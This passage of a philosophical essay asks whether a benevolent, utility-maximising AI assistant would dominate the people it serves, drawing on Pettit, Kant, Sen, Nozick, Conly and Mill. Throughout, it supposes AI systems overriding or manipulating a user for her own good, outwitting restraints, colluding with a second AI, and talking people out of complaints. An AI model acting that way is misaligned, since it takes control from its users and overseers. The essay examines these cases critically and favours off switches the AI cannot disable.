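A better proposal is that the AI should ask people what they want and then bring it about, as an executive carries out the decisions of a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks that power must be "hostage to reason", meaning that the powerful must justify what they do in terms people accept, and that people who are not convinced must be able to stop them. As a last resort, people can overthrow a government. But most people who write about superintelligence assume that it could outwit any attempt to restrain it, which is why they care so much about making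 it friendly. If so, Sparrow argues, nobody could make the AI keep consulting people.

The remaining option is to design the AI so that it can never want to act against people. Sparrow doubts that anyone could do this to a superintelligence, or that something with such limits would count as an agent. He also warns that fixing an AI's motives would lock in its idea of people's interests, which might turn out to be wrong. On agency, Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. That seems right, but an AI that could not want to harm Ruth might still override her whenever it thought this would do her good. To keep her free, its designers would have to make it unable to override her, not just friendly.

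Sparrow adds that people could not pass the eyeball test with a superintelligence. They would have reason to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them, and they could not be its equals because it would be so much more intelligent. But greater intelligence alone would not rule out the equality Pettit requires. His free citizens can differ greatly in wealth and influence, provided they have equal protection against interference, so someone could live freely beside a far cleverer neighbour. Sparrow's case depends on also assuming that superior intelligence would bring power that nobody could check. On that assumption, he concludes that people who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

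### Kant on paternal government

Immanuel Kant made a related objection in *Theory and Practice* (1793). He argues that a government founded on benevolence, like a father's towards his children, would be "the greatest conceivable despotism", because its subjects would have to rely on the ruler's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all.

People who depend on a ruler's kindness have the same problem as a slave. Their dependence on his judgement is a separate objection, because it treats adults like children who cannot tell what is good or bad for them. According to *Despotism*, an entry in a lexicon of Kant's philosophy, Kant held that the happiness of citizens is not a proper aim of the state at all. He contrasted the despot with a "patriotic" ruler, who treats citizens as independent people able to determine their own happiness.

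A government can avoid domination in Pettit's sense and still be paternal in Kant's. Suppose voters pass a law against climbing alone, for the climbers' own good. The law applies to everybody, people can challenge it in court, and the next parliament can repeal it. A climber would still have grounds for Kant's complaint that the law treats her as unfit to judge a risk to herself.

Being right about what is good for someone does not justify making the decision for them. If the assistant cancels Ruth's application to the village school, it had no business doing so, even if she would have been miserable there. Kant's objection therefore does not depend on whether paternalism makes people better or worse off, a question that accounts for much of the disagreement between John Stuart Mill and modern defenders of paternalism such as Sarah Conly.

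Small children cannot yet judge what will harm them, whereas adults can, even if someone cleverer would judge better. The argument that people really are children compared with a superintelligence overlooks this difference. Luck notes that someone could argue this way, but does not do so himself. If being a worse judge than somebody else meant losing the right to decide, the wisest person in a village could run everyone else's life. The argument is stronger when people cannot follow the relevant considerations at all, as with some medical decisions, though even then they can decide whom to trust.

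### Whether only the probability of interference matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a more sophisticated form of freedom as non-interference than Berlin's. They count possible as well as actual interference, and weigh it by how likely it would be if the person tried to act. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, explain how this deals with the usual examples. A slave who avoids trouble by flattering his master can't both speak his mind and be left alone, so he has fewer combinations of actions open to him than a free person has.

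On this view, a slave could be virtually as free as anyone else only if his master were extremely unlikely ever to interfere, whatever the slave did. The master would also have to be very unlikely to sell him, or to die without arranging his release. Carter and Shnayderman call this case "mind-bogglingly unrealistic".

Carter and Shnayderman also argue that the mere possibility of interference is not enough to make someone unfree. In their example, Mark naps at home, where his wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife. If that possibility made him unfree, he would be as unfree as a slave, and actually stabbing him would take away no further freedom because he would have none left. The example targets Christian List and Laura Valentini, who drop Pettit's requirement that the power to interfere be arbitrary. Pettit can answer that Mark's wife could not stab him with impunity. But they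 think Pettit faces a similar problem, since there is always some chance that a group will seize the state and gain unchecked power over everyone.

Pettit answers an argument of this kind by distinguishing an agent that already has power over someone from the possibility of an agent acquiring it. People should worry about a future coup in proportion to its probability. They should worry about an existing master's interference in the same way, but they can also object to his power itself, however unlikely he is to use it. This distinction blocks the conclusion that everyone is always unfree. It is less persuasive to someone who doubts that power matters when its holder will almost certainly never use it.

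The two sides agree more about an AI that optimises welfare than this suggests. Suppose the assistant lets Ruth be head pharmacist at the teaching hospital but would almost certainly block a move to the village school. She never tries to move, so it never blocks anything. Carter and Kramer would still say that she has little freedom to take the school job, because the assistant would very likely interfere if she tried. They can therefore join Pettit in objecting to any AI that steps in whenever it expects to do good.

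Carter and Kramer disagree with Pettit about an AI that has the power to interfere but reliably leaves people alone. Hardly any human master fits that description, but an AI does not have to grow old, and its builders might be able to fix its goals and prevent anyone from selling it. The case that Carter and Shnayderman dismiss as unrealistic is therefore close to something some AI developers might try to build. If the developers succeeded, Carter and Kramer would have to count Ruth as virtually free, while Pettit would say that she still had a master.

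People would also need a way to estimate the probability. They can judge a human master's temper from long experience of other humans, but an agent much more capable than they are might behave perfectly for years for reasons they could not discover, so their estimate would rest largely on trust. The risk could still be low even if no one could show it, so this does not refute the argument. But it strengthens a practical point of Kramer's, which Carter and Shnayderman quote, that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress.

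### States, parents and doctors

People already live under others who have a great deal of power over them, and few feel like slaves. In the case of the state, Pettit attributes this to citizens sharing control of it. An AI ruler might be better than human officials at treating like cases alike, and harder to bribe. Pettit once wondered, in a passage Luck quotes, whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described. But good behaviour would not be enough, because his citizens must also be able to remove a government that behaves badly.

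Parents are a harder case, since they have largely unchecked power over young children and most people think they should. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who accepts that parents dominate their children. Gheaus argues that removing this power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need, and favours the arrangement that provides both with the least domination. By the same reasoning, an AI could justifiably have such power over adults only if they could not get adequate care without it. Parents' power also ends as children grow up, but people might never catch up with a superintelligence.

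A large gap in knowledge need not lead to domination. A surgeon, for example, knows far more than his patient does about her gall bladder, and she may be unable to follow his reasoning, but she has a legal right to refuse the operation. If he could operate whenever he thought best, she would be much less free, even though he would be no more skilful than before.

Luck agrees with Sparrow that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but doubts that this would be so bad. He points out that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally to God, so anyone who accepts it should hope that God does not exist. Some people will accept that conclusion. Luck argues more directly by comparing two futures in which a decadent humanity plans to attack alien civilisations to protect its own luxury. In one, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient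 life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests and prevents the attack. The second future is better, so Luck concludes that people should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate them for the right reasons.

This argument is persuasive about the aliens but has little bearing on Ruth, whose choice of job threatens nobody. An AI could have the power to stop atrocities without having the power to arrange careers. Luck also leaves open who would check that the AI's reasons were the right ones.

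### Rules that people can change

A more promising reply is that people could build an AI whose rules they can change and whose decisions they can overturn, and that they can switch off. If they really could do these things, the AI would satisfy Pettit's conditions, however capable it was, but it is unclear whether they could in practice.

A person can contest only the decisions she knows about, so Ruth can't object that the assistant withheld a vacancy she never heard of. She also has to judge whether a decision served her interests as she sees them, perhaps with only the assistant's explanation to guide her. A much more capable agent could probably give a convincing explanation for almost anything. Since Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, a complaints procedure is no protection if the AI can talk people out of using it. A second AI could help by arguing Ruth's side,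 as a lawyer would, provided that the two AIs did not collude and that she could dismiss the second one as well.

Ruth doesn't need to understand why the assistant recommends a job in order to turn the job down, or to prove the assistant wrong in order to dismiss it. So in her own affairs she might keep control even of an assistant far more intelligent than she is, as she does with the surgeon. Her control would depend on whether the assistant could stop her refusal from taking effect, which depends on how people build it and what they connect it to.

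No one can refuse a legal code or a power grid alone, so people must act together to make decisions about them. Some critics object that a people able to check the state would itself dominate each citizen. Pettit replies that the people can act as a team only through a few ready plans, such as voting. Drivers, for example, jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no plan for jointly attacking cyclists.

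The same reasoning is less comforting when people want to get rid of something they depend on. Étienne de La Boétie argued in the sixteenth century that subjects who sustain a despot by obeying him and paying his taxes could bring him down by stopping. Pettit thinks this is a fallacy, because they have no shared plan for stopping and so no reason to expect that others will stop too. Similarly, even if each user of an AI could give it up, they might not be able to act together to remove one that ran their hospitals and banks. They would need a procedure that everyone knew in advance and that worked without the AI's cooperation. With such a procedure, a friendly AI need not be anyone's master, but Sparrow doubts that any would hold against a superintelligence, in which case the only safeguard is not to build one.

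On this view, people lose freedom when someone else has the final say. The assistant may have the power to overrule Ruth even when her choices take full effect, all her options are open and her wants are her own. Better results do not answer this complaint, because the assistant keeps that power. A kind master who doubled his slave's comforts would still own him. Someone might think the comforts worth being owned for, and Sparrow admits that in some circumstances people perhaps should agree to become an AI's pets. They would still be giving up freedom in return for welfare.

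## The case that a correct utility function already includes agency

Anyone who thinks Ruth loses something when an assistant guarantees her career, or keeps the power to overrule her, believes that more matters than how well the career goes. An economist might reply that the assistant has the wrong utility function. If Ruth wants to steer her own life, a function that represents what she wants will assign a lower value to a life that someone else steered. An assistant that maximises this function will take her wish into account. On this view there is nothing wrong with maximising itself, and the dystopia in *Why FAI will not be an expected utility maximizer* results from maximising the wrong function.

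### States, histories and policies

Whether the reply works depends on what a utility function can score. The simplest kind, u(s), scores only the final state of the world, s. A function over histories, u(h), scores the whole sequence of events that led to that state. A function of the form u(h, π) also takes in the optimiser's policy, π, which is its complete plan for what to do in every possible situation, including those that never arise.

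Some ordinary goals cannot be described as end states. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, imagines an author who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether the author has succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. The musician would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

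Ruth's wish that nobody steer her is a goal of this sort. Two lives could both end with her as head pharmacist, with the same skills, friends and memories of finding the job herself. In one life she did find it, while in the other the assistant arranged everything and removed the evidence. A utility function over end states gives both lives the same number. It could reward reliable records of who arranged what, but forging the records might then be easier for an optimiser than leaving her alone.

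A function over histories can separate those two lives, but not two assistants that did the same things with different plans. Suppose Ruth applies for the post and gets it, and the assistant does nothing. If she had not applied, one assistant would have left her alone, while the other would have arranged the merger that put her in the job anyway. The events are identical in both cases, as in Frankfurt's story of Black, who never has to intervene. The function therefore has to include the policy to express the wish that results should depend on Ruth's choices. An assistant's plan is also a fact about the world, stored somewhere in its program, so a detailed enough history already contains it. But the function must then take the program as an input as well as what happened to Ruth, and writing π separately makes this explicit.

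Whether the assistant dominates Ruth, in Pettit's sense, depends on what it could do, regardless of what it plans to do. What it could do depends on fairly ordinary facts, such as whether Ruth can switch it off. A utility function over histories can assign higher utility to those in which she can switch it off at any time.

Making the score depend on the optimiser's own policy barely changes the calculation, because the assistant still chooses the policy with the highest expected value, now of u(h, π). But it weakens the link to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which starts from a person's preferences over every gamble on the outcomes. If the outcomes include the policy, some of those gambles could never take place. For example, no policy of steering could lead to "Ruth gets the job from an assistant that would never steer her". A designer can still write the function down, but deriving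 it from Ruth's preferences would require Ruth to rank some impossible gambles.

### A maximiser that holds back

Suppose that if the assistant leaves Ruth alone, she has a 60 per cent chance of a career worth 80 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 50. If it steers her, she is certain to have a career worth 90. It could hold back, steer her from the start, or wait and steer her only if she is about to end up with the poorer career. Its utility function is

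U(h, π) = w(h) − c × s(h) − d × g(π)

Here w(h) is Ruth's welfare, and c and d are the sizes of the penalties. The term s(h) is 1 if the assistant actually steers her, and g(π) is 1 if its policy includes steering her in any situation; each is 0 otherwise. The table gives the expected utility of each policy.

| Policy | No penalties | c = 30, d = 0 | c = 30, d = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 68 | 68 | 68 |
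| Steer only if she is about to do badly | 84 | 72 | 57 |
| Steer from the start | 90 | 60 | 45 |

With no penalties, the assistant steers Ruth from the start. With a penalty of 30 for actually steering her, its best policy is to wait and correct her only when necessary, much like the AI that topped up her income to a million dollars. If its policy is penalised too, it holds back. It maximises its utility in all three columns, so an optimiser can leave people alone without contradicting itself. A penalty above 40 for actual steering would also make it hold back, but without a penalty on the policy, it would still have no reason to avoid a backup plan that was certain never to be used.

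In a sense the assistant still picks what happens, because it chooses to hold back. But under that policy Ruth's career can turn out well or badly, depending partly on what she does. Even if the assistant foresaw that she would end up with the career worth 50, it would let her go ahead, because steering her would score only 45.

The penalties also put a price on her agency. If the assistant foresaw a career worth only 40, it would steer her. Many people would want this, as they would want a friend to stop them from signing a ruinous contract. Someone who thinks that nobody may steer Ruth at any price needs a different sort of function, if there is one. (How the assistant recognises steering is another difficulty, since a small mistake in the definition could have large effects.)

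### Turning rules into rankings

Philosophers have long debated whether rules of conduct can become part of a score. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialise" another moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism agree with it about which acts are right. James Dreier's basic recipe, quoted in Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011), is to take whatever features of an action the theory treats as relevant and build them "into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence.

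The recipe depends on a broad idea of what an outcome is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually count everything that would be the case if the person performed the act, not only what the act causes, so the outcome includes the act itself. "Ruth becomes head pharmacist after the assistant steers her" and "Ruth becomes head pharmacist by her own efforts" are therefore different outcomes, and one can rank below the other.

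Economists can make the same move. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that people's preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. He calls an outcome that includes this process a "comprehensive outcome", and one that includes only the end result a "culmination outcome". A guest at a garden party might be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, yet refuse to rush to it himself, even though he would end up in the same chair. His preferences are consistent once the outcome includes who chose the chair, and he can maximise them. Comprehensive outcomes can accommodate both the guest's preference not to choose and Ruth's preference to choose for herself.

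People consequentialise for different reasons. Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* describes the appeal of ranking the worlds an agent could bring about, then telling the agent to bring about the highest-ranked one. Douglas Portmore wants to keep that idea while avoiding the ugly conclusions of classical utilitarianism. Dreier thinks two theories that agree about every act are one theory, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Seth Lazar has a practical reason: he wants to apply decision theory to moral rules so that they can guide people who don't know all the facts. His reason suits the designer of an assistant, who needs it to act sensibly when it is unsure whether something it says will manipulate Ruth.

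Critics often complain that the method gets the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross argued that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong. Ruth could similarly say that the assistant's score is lower because steering her is wrong, not the other way round. She may well be right, though an assistant with the right numbers would behave the same way. Her explanation becomes useful when someone has to extend the function to a new case, such as whether putting one vacancy at the top of a list counts as steering, because a bare list of penalties gives no guidance there.

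### Steering one person to protect five

Suppose an employment agency is about to manipulate five young pharmacists into jobs that suit the agency. Ruth sits on the committee that licenses it, and her assistant can stop the agency only by manipulating Ruth into voting against it. If the assistant's utility function subtracts 30 for each person whom anyone manipulates, it subtracts 150 if the assistant does nothing and 30 if it manipulates Ruth, so the assistant manipulates her.

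Robert Nozick described this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He used the term "utilitarianism of rights" for a view that aims to minimise the total number of rights violations. He thought rights usually work instead as side constraints, which limit what an agent may do rather than give it a total to raise or lower. If Ruth's right against manipulation is a side constraint, the assistant may not manipulate her, even though more people will be manipulated as a result.

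Consequentialisers answer by letting the ranking differ from one agent to another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal, yet most people think Abe should keep his word. Abe can rank his own broken promise below two broken by others, because he has a special responsibility for his own actions. The assistant could likewise count only its own steering. Manipulating Ruth would then count as a loss of 30, and leaving her alone would count as no loss. The assistant would still manipulate her today to avoid having to manipulate five people next year, unless the ranking also gives special weight to what it is doing now.

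*Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, by S. Andrew Schroeder, represents an absolute rule against lying as a ranking on which each agent gives infinite disvalue to her own lies. An infinite penalty for steering would make the assistant nearly useless. Almost anything it tells Ruth has some tiny chance of manipulating her, so almost every option would have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the assistant could not rank those options. Dreier suggests giving an absolute rule priority instead. The assistant would first compare options by how likely they were to involve steering, and consider Ruth's welfare only to break ties. It would then sacrifice any amount of her welfare to reduce the chance of steering from two in a billion to one in a billion. A usable function must either make the penalty finite or ignore some level of risk, and either will sometimes permit what an absolute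 rule forbids.

Brown shows that there are limits to what a single ranking can do. He treats a moral theory as a rule that picks out the permissible options in every possible choice. A theory is consequentialist if those options are always the highest on exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds. Brown proves that a theory passes this test only if it meets three conditions:

- Different people who face the same options have the same permissible ones.
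- At least one option is always permissible.
- If x is permissible and y is not when both are available, y is never permissible in any choice that includes x.

Side constraints fail the condition about different people because they require different people to rank the same worlds differently. Suppose that in one world I violate someone's rights and you violate nobody's, and in another world our roles are reversed. If each of us had to choose between these worlds, I should choose the one where you are the violator, and you should choose the one where I am.

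Designers could still build such an assistant, since a single machine can have its own function. But this weakens the reply, which started from the idea that the correct function belongs to the people the assistant serves. In the agency case, the five pharmacists might well want the assistant to manipulate Ruth. A penalty on the assistant's own conduct protects her, and the assistant could not find that penalty by adding up how much everyone wants each result. Its designers would have to give it a rule about how it may behave, which was Nozick's point.

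Brown's condition about x and y also rules out telling the assistant to do well enough and then stop, which is another natural way to protect people from too much help. Suppose any career is acceptable if it is worth at least 80 per cent of the best one available. In Brown's example, the options are worth 100, 80 and 120. The cut-off is 96, so the option worth 100 is acceptable and the one worth 80 is not. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cut-off drops to 80 and both become acceptable. The option worth 80 has gone from unacceptable to acceptable while the one worth 100 was acceptable throughout, which is impossible under a fixed ranking. So someone who wants an assistant to stop at "good enough" in this sense really does disagree with the maximiser. Ted Sider's theory that people may sacrifice their own welfare for others, as Ruth did for the rural hospital, fails the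 same condition.

### Two readers and one book

An assistant that serves many people might try to include their agency by satisfying all their preferences, including their preferences about running their own lives. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that this can't always work. He considers rules that turn the preferences of individuals into a preference for society, and asks for three things:

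- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule must work whatever preferences people have.
- *The Pareto principle.* If everyone prefers x to y, society prefers x to y.
- *Minimal liberalism.* At least two people each have a protected choice, meaning a pair of options between which their own preference settles society's preference.

The social preference must also leave society with a best option, so it can't be circular. This is a weaker requirement than the full ranking in Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem, as the lecture slides *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009) explain. Sen proved that no rule meets all these requirements.

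The proof uses two people, Mr Prude and Mr Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. According to an article on the website Econlib, Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have it go unread.

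| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Each man has a protected choice between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Prude prefers that nobody read it to reading it himself, so society must prefer "nobody" to "Prude". Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so society must prefer "Lewd" to "nobody". Both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by the Pareto principle society must too. These three preferences form a cycle, so whichever option society picks, it prefers another. Since the rule was supposed to work for all preferences, no such rule exists.

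Two assistants could both understand what Lewd and Prude want and still act differently. If an assistant left each man to make his own protected choice, Lewd would read the book and Prude would not, although both would prefer that only Prude read it. An assistant that acted on every shared preference would give the book to Prude and make sure he read it.

The economists Hillinger and Lapham attacked the theorem soon after it appeared. Sen replied in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply* that they had disputed his definition of liberalism but had not shown the theorem to be invalid. One way out is to ignore preferences about what other people read. That protects both men, but the assistant then no longer satisfies all their preferences. The two men could also agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. But once alone with it, Prude would have a reason to leave it unread,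 so somebody, probably the assistant, would have to watch him. Nozick proposed taking rights out of the ranking. Under his proposal, people first exercise their rights, which removes some options, and society then chooses among those that remain.

Replacing Sen's protected choices with Pettit's freedom from domination does not help either. Christian List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that the two are formally very similar and that Pettit's account faces a version of the same paradox.

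The theorem is consistent with a utility function that protects the two readers. A designer could assign 3 to Lewd reading the book, 2 to nobody reading it and 1 to Prude reading it, and an assistant could maximise that function. But the designer would have overruled a preference that both men share. Giving people whatever they want therefore doesn't guarantee their agency, even if they also want to decide for themselves.

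### Whether the reply is empty

The more a utility function can take into account, the easier it is to claim that the correct one would have included whatever someone complains about. Rohin Shah's argument suggests that this may be too easy. A traveller might pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Yudkowsky treats a case like this as a sign of incoherent preferences, because the traveller has paid $150 to end up where she began. But Ngo notes that if outcomes are whole histories, her preferences may be coherent, since she might prefer histories in which she travels in a circle.

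Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it does and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* therefore concludes that "Coherence is consistent with any behavior". Shah was arguing against the inference from consistent preferences to goals. If any behaviour maximises some function, the fact that a system maximises one can't show that it is pursuing a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this as technically sound, but holds that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

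The same problem arises in Ruth's case. An assistant that runs her whole life maximises some function over histories, and so does one that ignores her or acts at random. If the defender of maximising answers every complaint by saying that the correct function would have dealt with it, no complaint can succeed, but we also learn nothing about what the assistant will do.

Going back to judging only end states would exclude the author's thousand-year book and Ruth's wish to find her own job. It might not even show that the traveller is irrational. Ngo notes that she never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip, and someone determined to defend her could say that she values those differences.

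A utility function has content only if it gives the same value to some histories that differ. The one that made the assistant hold back depends on Ruth's welfare, on whether the assistant steers her and on whether it ever would, but not on the colour of her office or the day she applied. Some behaviour is therefore a mistake by its standard. Steering Ruth to raise her welfare by only 10 would be a mistake, because the penalties come to 45, and nobody could say that the assistant was maximising the function in that case without changing the function. Shah's argument relies on a function that depends on everything the agent does, and one can write that function only by copying the agent's behaviour.

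Brown's proof similarly depends on limiting what the description of an outcome can include. A defender of the 80 per cent rule could describe each outcome so that it includes the list of available options. Choosing a career worth 80 over one worth 120 would then be a different outcome from choosing the same career over one worth 60, and the rule would no longer violate Brown's condition. Brown objects that there would no longer be a single thing, the good, for everyone to maximise. He also thinks it is good for consequentialism that some theories don't fit it, since a view that agreed with every theory would be empty.

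Deciding what a utility function should leave out is a moral decision. A function that leaves out how Ruth got her job is still substantive, but it also leaves out what she is complaining about. So anyone who says that the correct function includes agency has to specify which facts about steering it includes and how much they count. They have to do this before seeing what the assistant does, and accept that the assistant will sometimes do things they dislike.

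### Maximising and choosing what to maximise

An optimiser need not leave people with no say, since its best policy can be to hold back. Several forms of the worry are therefore objections to the choice of utility function. If the assistant would have brought about the same career whatever Ruth did, its designers gave too little weight to its policy. If it hid vacancies or let her skills decline, they gave too little weight to her options and abilities. They could also penalise it for shaping her wants, but they would have to choose between the wants she had before and the ones she has now.

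The remaining complaints concern maximising, or at least common forms of it. If the penalty for overriding Ruth is finite, an assistant will override her when the gain is large enough. An assistant that minimises total steering will steer some people to protect others from being steered, and one that acts on every shared preference can't always respect each person's protected choices. A defender of maximising can avoid the last two results by changing the function, but then has to give up the simple idea that the assistant brings about whatever people most want.

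Domination fits neither description. If the assistant could overrule Ruth and holds back only because its utility function ranks that option highest, it still has the final say. So would a kind person who had the same power but didn't use a utility function. A better function helps only if the assistant's best policy under it is to give up that power, for example by giving Ruth an off switch that the assistant cannot disable, so that she no longer depends on the function.

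Someone also has to choose the utility function, and Miya Perry argues in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023) that no one could write down human values completely. What people want depends on their circumstances, she says, and people who think they fully understand their values will surprise themselves in a new environment. She thinks the hope of giving an AI a final answer about human values comes from a belief that humans are too stupid, evil or insane to decide their own fate. Her alternative is a chatbot diary, which she illustrates with a man who comes home miserable because a girl did not laugh at his jokes. The chatbot asks when else he has felt this way and helps him notice a pattern, without being given a definition of what he ought to want.

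Perry's objection is strong against a function meant to list everything people value so that an assistant can bring it about. It is weaker against one that penalises steering, because an assistant that mostly leaves Ruth's career to her needs to know much less about what she values. But someone still has to decide how large the penalty is. Perry admits that the trainers of Jimmy's chatbot would influence him significantly through the weights they gave it. If Ruth has no part in setting the penalty, other people have decided for her how far the assistant may go in running her life.

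## The case that welfare comes first, and what people will give up to choose for themselves

Whoever sets the penalty for steering Ruth decides how much of her welfare to give up to protect her agency. Some philosophers would set the penalty at or near zero. They may still think people should run their own lives, but only because those lives usually go better that way. That reason would no longer hold if a helper could reliably do better.

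### Agency as something people feel

Hedonists have the simplest argument for putting welfare first, because they think running one's own life is good for a person only to the extent that it feels good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls this kind of view a mental state theory, according to which nothing outside a person's consciousness is good or bad for her in itself. Suppose Ruth's life would feel exactly the same to her from beginning to end whether she found her post herself or the assistant secretly arranged it. A hedonist thinks the two lives are equally good for her, and that the second would be better if it contained one more pleasant afternoon.

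Hedonists can accept most objections to being managed. If Ruth discovers the steering and resents it, gets bored, or misses the pride of doing things herself, her life is worse, and the assistant should take that into account. But once the assistant has accounted for these feelings, anyone who thinks she has still lost something must describe a loss she never feels, and must be willing to make people's lives feel worse to prevent it. A patient in constant pain would be puzzled if told to endure another year of it so that she could find the right treatment herself.

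On this view, the case for leaving people alone depends on how good their helpers are. Hedonists can oppose most interference today because clumsy helpers make mistakes and cause resentment. Those reasons weaken as an assistant gets better at predicting what Ruth will enjoy and at going unnoticed.

### Saving people from their mistakes

In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly puts welfare first without relying on hedonism. She accepts that people have their own goals, but thinks they are often bad at reaching them. She therefore defends "coercive paternalism", laws that force people to do what is good for them. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, require people to save more, and limit how much they can borrow.

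Conly's argument starts with a man who is about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he refused to believe her warning, she would grab his arm, and hardly anyone would say she should have respected his decision. She thinks many ordinary choices are similar because people seriously harm themselves through an error in thinking, though in these cases telling them the facts often doesn't help. Smokers have read the warnings. Motorcyclists who ride without a helmet only "sort of know" that it is dangerous, because they do not vividly imagine life after a head injury. When Conly was writing, about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked, despite public education and expensive cigarettes, and she thinks most of them wished they didn't.

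Most philosophers who accept some paternalism try to confine it to a few cases. Joel Feinberg allowed it only when an action is involuntary. Others allow it when the person is incompetent, or when the harm is great and immediate. Conly replies that these conditions are all matters of degree. A tax that makes cigarettes unaffordable has the same effect as a ban, so it is hard to see why only the ban would be disrespectful. She also rejects nudges, which she thinks give "the worst of both worlds" because they manipulate people instead of reasoning with them and still let people smoke. She judges an intervention by whether it does more good than harm, counting the resentment it causes as a harm.

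The comparison with anti-freeze works best for people who regret what they do. Once the man learns that the bottle contains anti-freeze, he doesn't want it. But a smoker might fully understand the risk and still prefer forty years with cigarettes to fifty without. If the government calls this an error, it is telling him how much weight to give his goals instead of helping him reach them.

An AI assistant would make Conly's argument stronger in one way. A law treats all smokers alike, whereas an assistant could find the errors in Ruth's own plans and correct only those. If she never noticed the corrections, she would feel no resentment to count against interfering. Conly denies that her view justifies rule by experts. She thinks an elected government should make the laws, because biases are a general human weakness and nobody can justify power over others by claiming to be free of them. But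 that reasoning fails for an AI that doesn't share the biases. Conly could still insist that voters control such an AI, but she would need a different reason.

### Mill and the adviser who knows better

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known arguments against this kind of interference. One is that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Conly objects that people often fail to use this knowledge, and stay in situations that make them unhappy through inertia or because they won't admit a mistake. An assistant that had read all Ruth's messages for ten years, and knew how she slept after each kind of working day, might also know more about these things than she did. If it could predict better than she could which job she would enjoy, this argument would no longer give a reason to let her decide.

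The case for letting people choose for themselves would still have some force where there is not yet a fact about which option is right for them. Suppose Ruth is torn between the village school and the hospital, and either would suit her. If she chooses one and works at it for years, she may become someone for whom it was the right choice. The assistant could forecast how content she would be in each case, but it could not tell from that which of these people she ought to become.

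Mill also argued that choosing develops people. He compared the mental and moral powers to muscles, which grow only with use, and he quoted and agreed with Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that the purpose of human life is to develop one's powers as fully and harmoniously as possible. Conly uses a similar argument to defend paternalism. Following Aristotle, she says that people get better at making good decisions by making them, even under guidance, so paternalistic laws will improve their judgement. That may be true of a pupil whose teacher corrects her work, but it is less plausible for a ban, which gives a would-be smoker no decision to practise on.

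An optimiser could take Mill's point into account by leaving Ruth enough decisions to keep her judgement sharp. But if the assistant will always be there and never fails, she has little practical need for good judgement. The argument then works only if well-developed abilities are good in themselves, or if people should be prepared in case the assistant goes wrong, which is hard to dismiss in practice.

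Mill's remaining argument does not depend on who knows more. In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he accepts that it would be absurd to ignore what other people's experience has shown about how to live, and that the young should learn it. But he thinks it is the privilege of a mature person to interpret that experience in their own way. Mill says that a person's own way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn and try court cases, and thinks the world would lose a good deal if they replaced people.

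On this argument, Ruth's own choosing is part of her welfare, so better predictions do not answer it. But Mill called individuality *one* of the elements of well-being, so an optimiser could accept everything he said about it and still sometimes trade it for the others. Conly thinks Mill overrated how much liberty promotes individuality, because people left alone tend to copy one another. On her view, a government that forces children to learn critical skills does more for individuality than one that leaves them to their community's opinions.

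### Preferences that nobody holds

When Conly talks of error, she assumes that people have goals which their bad reasoning prevents them from reaching. Many behavioural economists similarly treat people's inconsistent choices as mistakes, and try to work out what each person would have chosen with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification". They argue that it relies on an implausible picture of human beings, in which a rational agent with consistent preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices.

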